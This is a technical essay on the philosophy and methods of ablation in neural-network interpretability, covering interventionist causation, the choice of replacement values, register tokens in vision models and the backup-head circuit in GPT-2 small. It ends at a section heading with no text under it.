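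Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, argued that Woodward's theory, Craver's account and the arguments against causation between levels cannot all be true. Romero proposed interpreting the experiments as fat-handed interventions, which change the whole and the part together, so that neither has to act on the other.

Woodward amended his conditions in 2011 to allow paths that run through whatever the target consists of. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that whole and part then count as causes of each other, which most defenders of mechanisms deny. They remove the contradiction by requiring that causes change before their effects, but find that mutual manipulability is then no longer evidence of constitution by itself. They therefore count the fat-handedness as evidence. If every attempt to change the folding also changes something in the cells, the best explanation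 is that the cells' activity is part of the folding. Baumgartner and Casini (2016), in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, go further and define constitution by the impossibility of separate interventions.

An intervention that changes many parts at once doesn't show which of them matter. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore ask for horizontally surgical interventions, which may act on several levels but directly change only one variable on each, with part and whole changing simultaneously. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors in series, whose gains add up to the overall gain, and some heat sinks that contribute nothing to it. Warming the whole case could change all of these parts and the overall gain together. But if an engineer changes only the first transistor's gain and the overall gain changes at the same moment, that transistor must belong to the mechanism, because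 a change in the whole must be realised by a change in some part, and the engineer changed only one.

They argue that this is enough to establish constitution, and only suggest that it might also be required. Requiring it would be a poor rule for networks, because a redundant head can belong to a mechanism even if changing it alone leaves the output the same. Baumgartner and Gebharter exclude such cases from the start by assuming that additional interventions or the experimental set-up cancel any compensating responses, which they describe as a standard assumption of the mutual manipulability approach. An experiment that ablates a single head and lets the rest of the network respond does not meet this assumption.

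Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that mutual manipulability is a rule for gathering evidence, which the critics mistook for a definition. They redescribe the whole as a process with an input and an output. When someone taps a roundworm on the head, it moves backwards, and a neuron is part of the mechanism if it lies causally between the tap and the movement. The experimenter who taps the worm intervenes on the input and does not need to intervene on the whole.

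This picture fits a transformer well. The prompt is the input, the logits are the output, and head 9.9 is a separate variable between them. Ablating the head is an ordinary intervention on an intermediate cause, so the puzzle about wholes and parts doesn't arise. The puzzle does arise for a variable with no separate location in the network, such as "the name that occurs twice". That variable consists of activations, so a researcher can change it only by changing them, along with whatever else they encode.

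### What overwriting an activation does

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's variables with perfect precision, which nobody can do with weather, brains or economies. Let $X$ be the output vector of head 9.9 and $Y$ the logit difference. Overwriting $X$ changes it, cuts it off from its usual causes, and affects the logits only through whatever reads the new vector. The independence condition also holds if the researcher compares two runs on the same prompt, because every other cause of the output starts out the same in both. It fails if the researcher inserts one activation into prompts that already favour "Mary" and another into prompts that favour "John". The difference between the two groups is then partly due to the prompts, which is the same mistake as giving the pill to the young.

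Overwriting an activation is about as close to an ideal intervention on that activation as experiments get. The common objections to ablation matter because researchers usually want to intervene on something else.

One complaint is that a site may carry several variables. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, $n$ for the name and $p$ for its position in the sentence, and the score is $y = 2n + p$. With $n = p = 1$, the score is 3. Setting the head's whole output to zero removes all 3 points, but the name accounts for only 2 of them. If the score were $y = n - p$, the ablation would change nothing, although the name matters. In both cases, overwriting the head is a fat-handed intervention on the name because it also changes the position, and it can overstate or understate the name's effect. Woodward's amendment does not help, because it allows an intervention to change the numbers that make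 up the name, and the position is not one of them.

The new value may also be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector on every input. Zeroing that vector gives the later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training, and the output may collapse. This violates none of Woodward's conditions, because the collapse is a real effect of zeroing the vector and the effect reaches the output through that vector. But we can't infer from it how the network works on ordinary inputs, where the vector is never zero. Similarly, a patch that activates one of the dormant pathways mentioned earlier violates no condition as an intervention on the activation, because the pathway starts there. The same patch is fat-handed as an intervention on an encoded variable if the pathway bypasses that variable.

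Normalisation is the subtlest case, because removing a component can change the output even if the component wrote nothing in the direction the output reads. For example, if we ignore the centring step, suppose one component writes $(3, 0)$ to the residual stream and another writes $(0, 4)$. The stream is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so an output that reads the second number gets $4/5 = 0.8$ after normalisation. Without the first component, the stream is $(0, 4)$, which has length 4, and the output rises by a quarter to 1. This change correctly measures the first component's total effect, but it does not mean that the component was writing against the answer.

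The table gives the verdict on each complaint for the two kinds of target.

| Complaint | Target is the activation | Target is a variable that the activation encodes |
|---|---|---|
| The site carries several variables | No breach | Breaks the condition on paths if the others also affect the output |
| The new value clashes with the rest of the state | No breach, but the result may not hold in normal operation | Breaks it only if the odd state affects the output by a route that avoids the variable |
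| Normalisation rescales everything else | No breach, since the rescaling belongs to the total effect | Breaks it if the vector's length is not part of the variable |

### Which interventions to accept

Researchers disagree about how much these problems should count against ablation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call head ablation "the strongest available method for validating mechanistic explanations". They are right when comparing it with methods that only observe, such as plotting which words a head attends to, because a plot cannot distinguish a head that affects the answer from one that merely varies with it. They also argue that if removing a head makes performance worse, the head must have been contributing causally. This is true, but a head can contribute without carrying any information about the input, like the one in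 the example above that adds the same vector every time. Kadem and Zheng list unusual activations and heads with several functions among the method's limitations.

The view at the opposite extreme is that only naturally occurring states are legitimate. Millière and Buckner come close to this view in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, where they require that changes in behaviour after an intervention should not be explainable as mere departures from the training set. The clearest statement of the view is Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, an unsigned web guide to testing circuits. It treats zero ablation as suspect on Woodward's grounds, because an unnatural zero may trigger normalisation effects that form a confounding path, and it prefers replacement values sampled from the component's own distribution.

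This misreads Woodward, because the path through normalisation begins at the ablated component. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even those who require interventions to be possible should ask only for a coherent description of the intervention and its results, and that some physically impossible interventions would meet this standard. The guide also departs from its own preference in one test, which adds noise of up to four standard deviations to a component.

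Staying close to natural values is sensible practical advice, but it cannot be a strict rule. Mueller defines a counterfactual activation as one that the component would not naturally take on the given input. Every informative intervention inserts such a value, because inserting the natural one changes nothing. Researchers could ensure that the network reaches every complete internal state by itself only by limiting themselves to changing the prompt, which changes every component at once. A workable rule is that the inserted value should occur on some input. Even then, inserting a vector from one prompt into another prompt's residual stream may create a combination that no prompt produces. Later sections report measurements of how much this distorts results.

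On a third view, whether an intervention is legitimate depends on the claim being tested. Woodward's definition supports this view because he defines an intervention only for a given target and outcome. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they want to estimate and the class of interventions that would let them estimate it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts and that the best division depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

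If an intervention's legitimacy depends on the question it is meant to answer, a researcher can excuse any awkward result as the answer to some other question. But once the researcher names the target, the intervention either meets the conditions for legitimacy or it doesn't. The claim "Zeroing head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by this much on these prompts" requires only a correct implementation. The claim "The model uses the name in head 9.9" also requires evidence that the intervention changed the name and affected the answer only through that change.

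### Averages and single prompts

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. Associational claims are about whether two things go together, interventional claims are about whether changing one changes the other, and counterfactual claims are about whether changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at the next.

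The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, we can say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, we can say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but we can't assume the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying). The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked.

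An ablation's average effect can differ greatly from its effects on individual prompts. If an ablation raises the logit difference by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Joshi and colleagues conclude that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

For the activations themselves this seems too pessimistic. A doctor cannot give the same patient the pill and also withhold it, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* makes the reason explicit: a network has no randomness inside it, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always produce the same output, and chance enters only when researchers sample the inputs or the interventions. To learn what zeroing head 9.9 would have done on one prompt, one can simply do it. (If the model picks its words at random from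 its probabilities, comparing the logits avoids that source of chance.)

The pessimism is justified for counterfactuals about concepts. We can't directly test whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful until we know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm and nothing else. We can't learn this by rerunning the prompt. The obstacle is again finding an intervention on the right variable.

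### Ablation within causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues offer a common framework for these experiments. They treat the network as a causal model, $\mathcal{L}$, and the researcher's hypothesis about its algorithm as a much smaller causal model, $\mathcal{H}$. The researcher aligns each variable $Z$ in the hypothesis with a set of activations $A$ in the network. The hypothesis is a faithful simplification if interventions on $Z$ and the matching interventions on $A$ have matching results.

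The main test is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* treats as another name for activation patching. The researcher applies it to the network and to the hypothesis alike. For a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, the test is whether

$$\mathcal{L}(b)\ \text{with}\ A \leftarrow A(s) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{H}(b)\ \text{with}\ Z \leftarrow Z(s)$$

give the same answer. Take the hypothesis that $Z$ is the name that occurs twice and that the model outputs the other name. On the prompt in which John gives the drink, the answer is "Mary". If one sets $Z$ to its value from the prompt in which Mary gives it, the hypothesis predicts "John", and patching the aligned heads should make the network prefer "John" too. The share of input pairs on which the two models agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

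The framework distinguishes three kinds of intervention. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, such as setting a neuron to zero. A soft intervention replaces the rule that computes the variable with another rule. An interventional, a term that Geiger and colleagues introduce, turns the old rule into a new one and so can keep parts of it. They need interventionals because hard and soft interventions replace everything about a variable, and so cannot isolate a quantity spread over many neurons that also carry other quantities. In the example with $n$ and $p$, zeroing the head is a hard intervention, and changing $n$ while $p$ keeps its normal value is an interventional. When the name lies along some mixture of neurons, one first has to rewrite the activation in coordinates that separate the name from the position.

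Ablation is a special case with a very simple hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues call this hypothesis a three-variable collider, in which the input and the state of the component (working or ablated) are separate causes of the output. Causal mediation has a richer hypothesis, a chain in which the input determines the component's value and that value determines the output. The collider has no arrow from the input to the component, so it doesn't describe what the component computes. An ablation that destroys the behaviour confirms only that the output depends on whether the component works, as with the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

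The framework also does not determine which replacement value an ablation should use. Zero, the average activation and another input's activation are all hard interventions once the researcher has fixed the value, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one. Agreement between the two models does not prove that the alignment is right. The Mary and John prompts change the name and its position together, so heads that carry only the position would score perfectly as carriers of the name. Distinguishing the two hypotheses requires prompt pairs that change one and keep the other fixed.

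## Removing one component: the value put in its place

A researcher who removes a component from a running network has to put some value in its place, even if only zeros, because later components still read a vector from there. Causal abstraction does not settle which replacement to use, so researchers have to choose based on what each one measures.

### Four replacement values

Let $a(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, $f(x)$ the network's normal output, and $f(x, v)$ its output on $x$ when a researcher overwrites the activation with $v$. The four standard ablations differ only in $v$.

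| Ablation | Replacement $v$ | What later components receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Nothing from this component, not even its usual level |
| Mean | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[a(X)]$ | Its usual level, without the variation between inputs |
| Resample | $a(X')$, with $X'$ drawn independently of $x$ | A real activation that belongs to another input |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X, v), f(X))\big]$ | The constant that does the least damage |

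Here $X$ and $X'$ are random inputs from some reference set, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far the altered output is from the normal one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method. Their loss is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions over the next token agree and grows as they move apart. They define a component's importance as the loss that remains with the best constant in place:

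$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(X, a^*), f(X))\big].$$

No formula gives $a^*$, so it is approximated by gradient descent starting from the mean. The ablated model's output is compared with the model's normal output, not with the right answer, so a component that makes the model worse can also count as important.

In all four cases the replacement is independent of $x$, which Li and Janson call total ablation. Adding random noise to an activation is only a partial ablation, because some of the original value remains. Activation patching from a matched prompt, which Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation, is also partial, because whatever the two prompts share can still reach the output.

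Any activation equals its mean plus a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge in language models during reasoning training, uses this split to explain what each ablation method removes. Zero ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, and resample ablation keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with the deviation from another input.

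The mean depends on the reference set. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve what is constant. The template averages for the Mary and John prompts therefore keep the grammar, which an average over random web pages would lose. The choice of reference set also changes the scores of whole circuits.

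Replacing an activation with its average can still reveal the input. Li and Janson's prompts for the indirect object task had different lengths, and only the longest reached the last position, so the mean there was that prompt's own activation. They fixed this by pooling the later positions when computing the mean. They also did not ablate the padding token at the start of every prompt, which is always the same and which heads often attend to when no other token gives a strong signal.

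*The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses the difference between mean ablation and resample ablation. Mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[a(X')])$, the effect of the average activation. Resample ablation, averaged over many draws, computes the average of the effects, $\mathbb{E}[f(x, a(X'))]$. The two agree if the later computation is linear in the activation. Linearity would also justify using the mean as the replacement, because the mean is the optimal constant when the computation is linear and the loss is squared error. Real networks are far from linear, and Li and Janson point out that the mean can then be an arbitrarily bad choice.

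### A component that always outputs 5

Suppose a component's output $a$ is 5 on every input, and a later part of the network multiplies it by another signal $s$, so that $y = a \cdot s$. If $s = 2$, then $y = 10$. Zero ablation makes $y$ equal 0 whatever $s$ is, so the component looks vital. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with 5, which changes nothing, so the component looks irrelevant. Resample and optimal ablation give the same result as mean ablation.

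Both results are correct. The component carries no information about the input, but the network can't work without the 5. An engineer could safely delete the component by building a fixed 5 into the later part, and mean ablation in effect tests whether that would work.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer's residual stream in LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, were enormous. The largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median size was 0.2. Setting these few numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing equally many numbers of ordinary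 size did no harm. Setting the enormous numbers to their means instead left the perplexity at 5.47 and the accuracy at 68.94%.

Sun and colleagues found that these numbers act through attention. Later heads put most of their attention on the few tokens that hold them, and the value vectors from those tokens add nearly the same thing at every position. The model has in effect learned a constant and stored it in the first word and the first full stop. Anyone who tested those positions only by zeroing could easily conclude, mistakenly, that they hold crucial information about the text.

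### A component that outputs +1 or −1

Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Its mean output is 0, so zero and mean ablation are the same experiment, and both insert a value the component never outputs. How much harm this does depends on the later computation.

If a component's output $a$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and the later part of the network computes $y = a^2 s$, the sign of $a$ makes no difference because $a^2$ is always 1. Resampling $a$ leaves $y$ unchanged, which is correct, since $y$ uses none of the component's information. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with 0, which sets $y$ to 0 and makes the component look essential.

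Suppose instead that the sign determines which of two answers is right, and that the logit difference between them is $10a$. The model then gives the right answer a probability of more than 99.99%. Mean ablation makes the difference 0 and the probabilities 50–50, which is appropriate for a model that no longer has any information about which answer is right. The loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and by symmetry no other constant gives a lower loss. Resampling inserts the right sign half the time. The other half of the time, it makes the model almost certain of the wrong answer, with a loss of about 10, so the average loss is about 5.

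The value that never occurs is therefore the worst choice in the first network and the best in the second. Resampling always inserts a value that does occur, but in the second network it adds more than 4 to the loss because that value gives the model false information.

### Lost information and abnormal input

Li and Janson call the two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that later components would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value. The value can make the network treat the input as a different one, like the false clue above, or it can conflict with information from the other components and put the network into a state it never reached in training.

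They consider this more precise than the usual complaint that an ablation creates off-distribution activations. A network's activations are so closely tied together that one can often recover a neuron's value from the rest of its layer. Almost any replacement therefore produces a combination that never occurs naturally, and many such combinations are harmless because later components respond as before.

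To estimate the shares, they first prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss than the optimal one. A random replacement draws a constant from a distribution, and every constant has an expected loss at least as large as that of $a^*$, so the average over draws does too. The network with $a^*$ has no more information about the input than the others, so missing information can't explain any loss above $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, and they attribute all of this excess to spoofing.

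They then ablated every attention head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
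| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing thus accounts for about 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 82% from resampling and 67% from mean ablation. These are low estimates, because gradient descent may not find the best constant, and even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches that of counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as the best of the earlier methods when a good matched prompt exists. For half of the components, the optimal loss is at least 88.9% of the counterfactual loss, so the other half must account for almost all of the large gap between the two averages.

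Under this split, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is zero for the component that always outputs 5, so all the damage from zero ablation counts as spoofing. That is reasonable if importance means carrying information, but it ignores the component's role in supplying a constant. $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ can also be small when the best constant lets a backup take over, because Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component.

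In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia ablated blocks of several image classifiers by replacing each block's output with its mean, which shifts the residual stream by a vector. As a control, they left the output in place and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same norm and enters at the same point but has no relation to what the block computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, the damage is weak evidence about the block's content.

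In the smallest version of MambaVision, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled vectors lowered it by almost the same amount, with a 90% interval for the average difference of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, mean ablation of a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled vector did, so the test can detect lost content. Kousar and Zia grant that the two results agree in MambaVision partly because its blocks matter little individually. The shuffled vector also leaves the block's own output in the stream, so the test measures how fragile the network is at that point and does not remove information.

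### Register tokens in image models

Vision transformers provide a clear recent example of how replacing a component's output with zeros can mislead. These models cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token, and an additional class token collects information about the whole image. Large vision transformers also tend to store global information in the tokens of uninformative patches, which spoils those patches' features. Designers therefore added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, to hold that information instead.

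Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested whether the models need what the registers contain. They used DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of image models from Meta, in versions with four registers. After every layer from the first onwards, they overwrote the registers in one of four ways:

- with zeros;
- with the average register activations for that layer, taken over 5,000 images;
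- with random noise of the same mean and variance;
- with the registers of other images in the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer.

They then measured how well a linear classifier could predict an image's class from the final features, and how well another could label the regions of an image (segmentation). The table gives their results for the smaller models, as percentages.

| Registers replaced with | DINOv2, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, classification | DINOv3, segmentation |
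|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 points, while no other replacement lowered either model's accuracy by more than 0.3 points. The pattern was the same in models about four times as large and in a third task, matching corresponding points between two images.

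Two controls make the result more convincing. Zeroing four random patch tokens in the smaller models lowered performance by about one point at most, so a few zero vectors do not always ruin the features. Replacing the class token with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, so mean replacement can reveal a dependence on a token's content.

The attention patterns suggest how zeroing the registers causes damage. It made attention in DINOv3's last layer diverge from normal 177 times as much as mean replacement did, and the divergence grew from layer to layer. The later layers had never received a zero vector in those positions during training.

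The evidence is stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3. The plausible replacements left DINOv3's patch features almost identical to the originals, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998, compared with about 0.95 for DINOv2. The replacements hardly disturbed DINOv3, although Parodi and colleagues cite both figures as proof of disturbance. This is probably because DINOv3's registers differ little between images in any way that the patches use. All the tests used features from a frozen model, and Parodi and colleagues leave open whether register content matters during further training.

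Sun and colleagues had reported the main result for DINOv2 two years earlier. In four sizes of the model, they set every register at every layer to its mean, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. They concluded that the registers act as learned constants, like the massive activations in language models. The 2026 study adds the comparison with zeroing, the noise and shuffling controls, DINOv3, and tasks that depend on individual patches.

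### When zero is a natural value

Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation "slightly more principled" than zero ablation because zero has no special meaning for an activation. That is true of the output of a typical head, but not of a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Such a feature is inactive on most inputs, so zero is its usual value, and throughout training later layers have received activations without its contribution. Setting the feature to zero represents the absence of whatever it responds to, while setting it to its mean gives it a weak activation that may rarely occur. Zero can still be inconsistent with the rest of the network's state. For example, removing a feature for "John has occurred twice" while the features for both occurrences stay active creates a combination that no sentence produces.

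Training with dropout can also make zero a natural replacement value. Dropout sets random activations to zero, so the network learns to treat a zero as a missing part. Li and Janson agree that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately, but they advise against retraining a network with dropout just to study it. Retraining would produce a different network with more redundancy, because dropout favors components that can substitute for each other.

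In other cases zero is harmless because it is close to the mean. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) tested this for weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns, in the language model Gemma-3-1B. Replacing the damaged weights with zero or with their overall mean gave nearly the same change in output, with a median difference of about 2%.

*Thinking Sparks!* defends zero ablation on different grounds. Its experiments test what happens when a group of heads is turned off completely, as in pruning, so it is correct to remove the usual level of the heads' output along with its variation. The paper therefore treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the heads, not as a faithful estimate of what they do on ordinary inputs.

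### Objections to any constant

Even a well-chosen constant has the weakness of freezing a component that normally varies. Suppose a model predicts house prices, and one component is irrelevant to them, but the model happens to give higher answers when that component sits exactly at its mean, a value it never takes otherwise. Mean ablation will seem to do harm on houses whose price the model usually overestimates and to help on houses it usually underestimates. Resampling avoids this by inserting only values that the component really takes.

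Each resampled value pushes the network towards one particular wrong input, and a single draw may be unrepresentative, so researchers have to average over many draws. The average loss in Li and Janson's experiment was almost as high for resampling as for zeroing (0.0559 against 0.0584). This is acceptable when testing whether a component's variation matters at all, because a misleading value has an effect only if the rest of the network uses it. But resampling is a poor way to measure how much the network would lose without the component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of one intervention, and that the data determine the dose.

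Li and Janson also suggest fitting $k$ constants and using, for each input, the one that gives the lowest loss. For the component that outputs +1 or −1 and decides between two answers, the loss is 0.69 with one constant and zero with two, which shows that the component sorts inputs into two classes and conveys nothing else. Because the choice of constant gives back some information about the input, this is no longer an ablation, but it tests what kind of information the component carries, which a single constant cannot do.

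### How often the choice changes the conclusion

Some findings hold whichever replacement value is used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from Alibaba, that seem to specialise in particular domains. In every domain, ablating the domain's own neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating other domains' neurons did, under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. Such a comparison is fairly safe because the replacement distorts both sides.

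Other findings change considerably with the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well the effect of ablating each head alone identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zeros as the replacement, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means.

Li and Janson found a larger change when they looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a bigger version of GPT-2. The standard method is denoising on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", scored by the share of the probability of "Paris" it recovers. The original version corrupts the subject with random noise, but Li and Janson replaced the subject with a fitted constant. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had removed less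 of the information.

With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. Restoring groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Recovery was therefore concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise. Li and Janson fitted the constant to maximize recovery, which may explain part of the higher peak but can't explain the lower recovery in the middle layers.

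## Removing several components together

Changing the replacement value doesn't help when another component takes over the function of the one removed. Researchers then have to decide which components to remove together. The best-studied case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the sentence about Mary and John. They discovered part of it only by removing three heads at once.

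### The circuit for Mary and John

The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, and Wang and colleagues sorted those 26 into seven classes. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John".

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
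| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last word, read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend like name movers, but lower the score of the name |
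| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little unless the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which measures how much a head influences a chosen receiver. It takes the original prompt and a second one with three unrelated names, and has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every activation.
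2. Run the original prompt again, giving the head its activation from the second prompt and freezing all other heads at their original activations. The MLPs and normalisation still respond. Store the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the stored value, and measure the change in logit difference.

Wang and colleagues first used the end of the residual stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers, lowered the logit difference most, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Those heads' values came mainly from two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous token heads. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' keys added three more heads, 0.10,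 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention patterns are less clean.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also separated the name from its position, which the pair of prompts about Mary and John cannot do. It replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from prompts that reversed one signal or both. The logit difference fell from its normal 3.55 to −0.99 with the position reversed, to 1.77 with the name reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. The separate drops add up to 6.32, close to the joint drop of 6.71, so the joint effect can be predicted well from the single ones.

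### Three heads that seem dispensable

Most classes contain several heads that do the same job, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching in the ablated model, heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, 11.2 attends more to "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John". The label "backup" therefore describes how these heads' effects change after the removal, not a single operation they all perform.

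*Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal on a single sentence template, with zeros as the replacement. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57. The paper also removed the backups, alone and together with the name movers.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

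Removing all eleven components together did 1.9 times the summed damage of the separate removals. For a random set of the same size, the damage from joint removal was about equal to the sum. Each group looks almost dispensable when removed alone because the other group is still there.

Single ablations would barely have distinguished the name movers, whose individual drops sum to only 0.30. Path patching found them because it freezes the heads that would otherwise have compensated. It missed the backup heads because they write little to the output in the intact model.

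The eight backups are only part of the explanation, because a logit difference of 1.27 remains when all eleven heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also measures the heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. Removing the name movers eliminated their contribution of 2.52. The backups' contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The 133 include the negative name movers, which Wang and colleagues found subtract less after the removal. This is not a case of pure preemption either, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before the removal.

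### Interaction terms

The excess damage from a joint removal is an interaction. Let $\Delta(S)$ be the drop in the score when one removes the set $S$. For two components,

$$I_{ab} = \Delta(ab) - \Delta(a) - \Delta(b),$$

and for three, one subtracts everything that the singles and pairs already explain:

$$I_{abc} = \Delta(abc) - \Delta(ab) - \Delta(ac) - \Delta(bc) + \Delta(a) + \Delta(b) + \Delta(c).$$

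Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the effect of patching any set of components is the sum of their single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more. The theorem holds for any model because it rearranges the definitions, so the size of the interactions still has to be measured.

In the network $y = \max(a, b)$ from the discussion of redundant causes, both single drops are 0 and the joint drop is 1, so $I_{ab} = 1$. Like the Shapley value, the interaction is the same for overdetermination and preemption, so it can show that there is redundancy but not which kind. With three interchangeable components, removing any one or two has no effect and only the three-way interaction is 1, so testing all pairs would miss the redundancy.

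Interactions can arise because later computation is nonlinear, as with the maximum, or because one component responds to another. For example, let $y = a + b$, where $a = 1$ and $b = 1 - a$. Both equations are linear, but removing either component alone leaves $y$ at 1, and removing both gives 0.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single head and the rest of the model. Noising a backup head gives it a low score because a negative interaction with the other heads, which are still working, cancels part of its effect.

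Joint effects can also shrink as the set grows. On 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with their activations from the prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 3.68, compared with about 4.7 when only the 26 heads of the circuit were patched. The other 118 heads evidently lower the logit difference once the circuit is patched, so patching them too restores about 1 point. The damage from patching a large set is therefore not an upper limit on the damage from patching part of it.

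### How conditional co-ablation works

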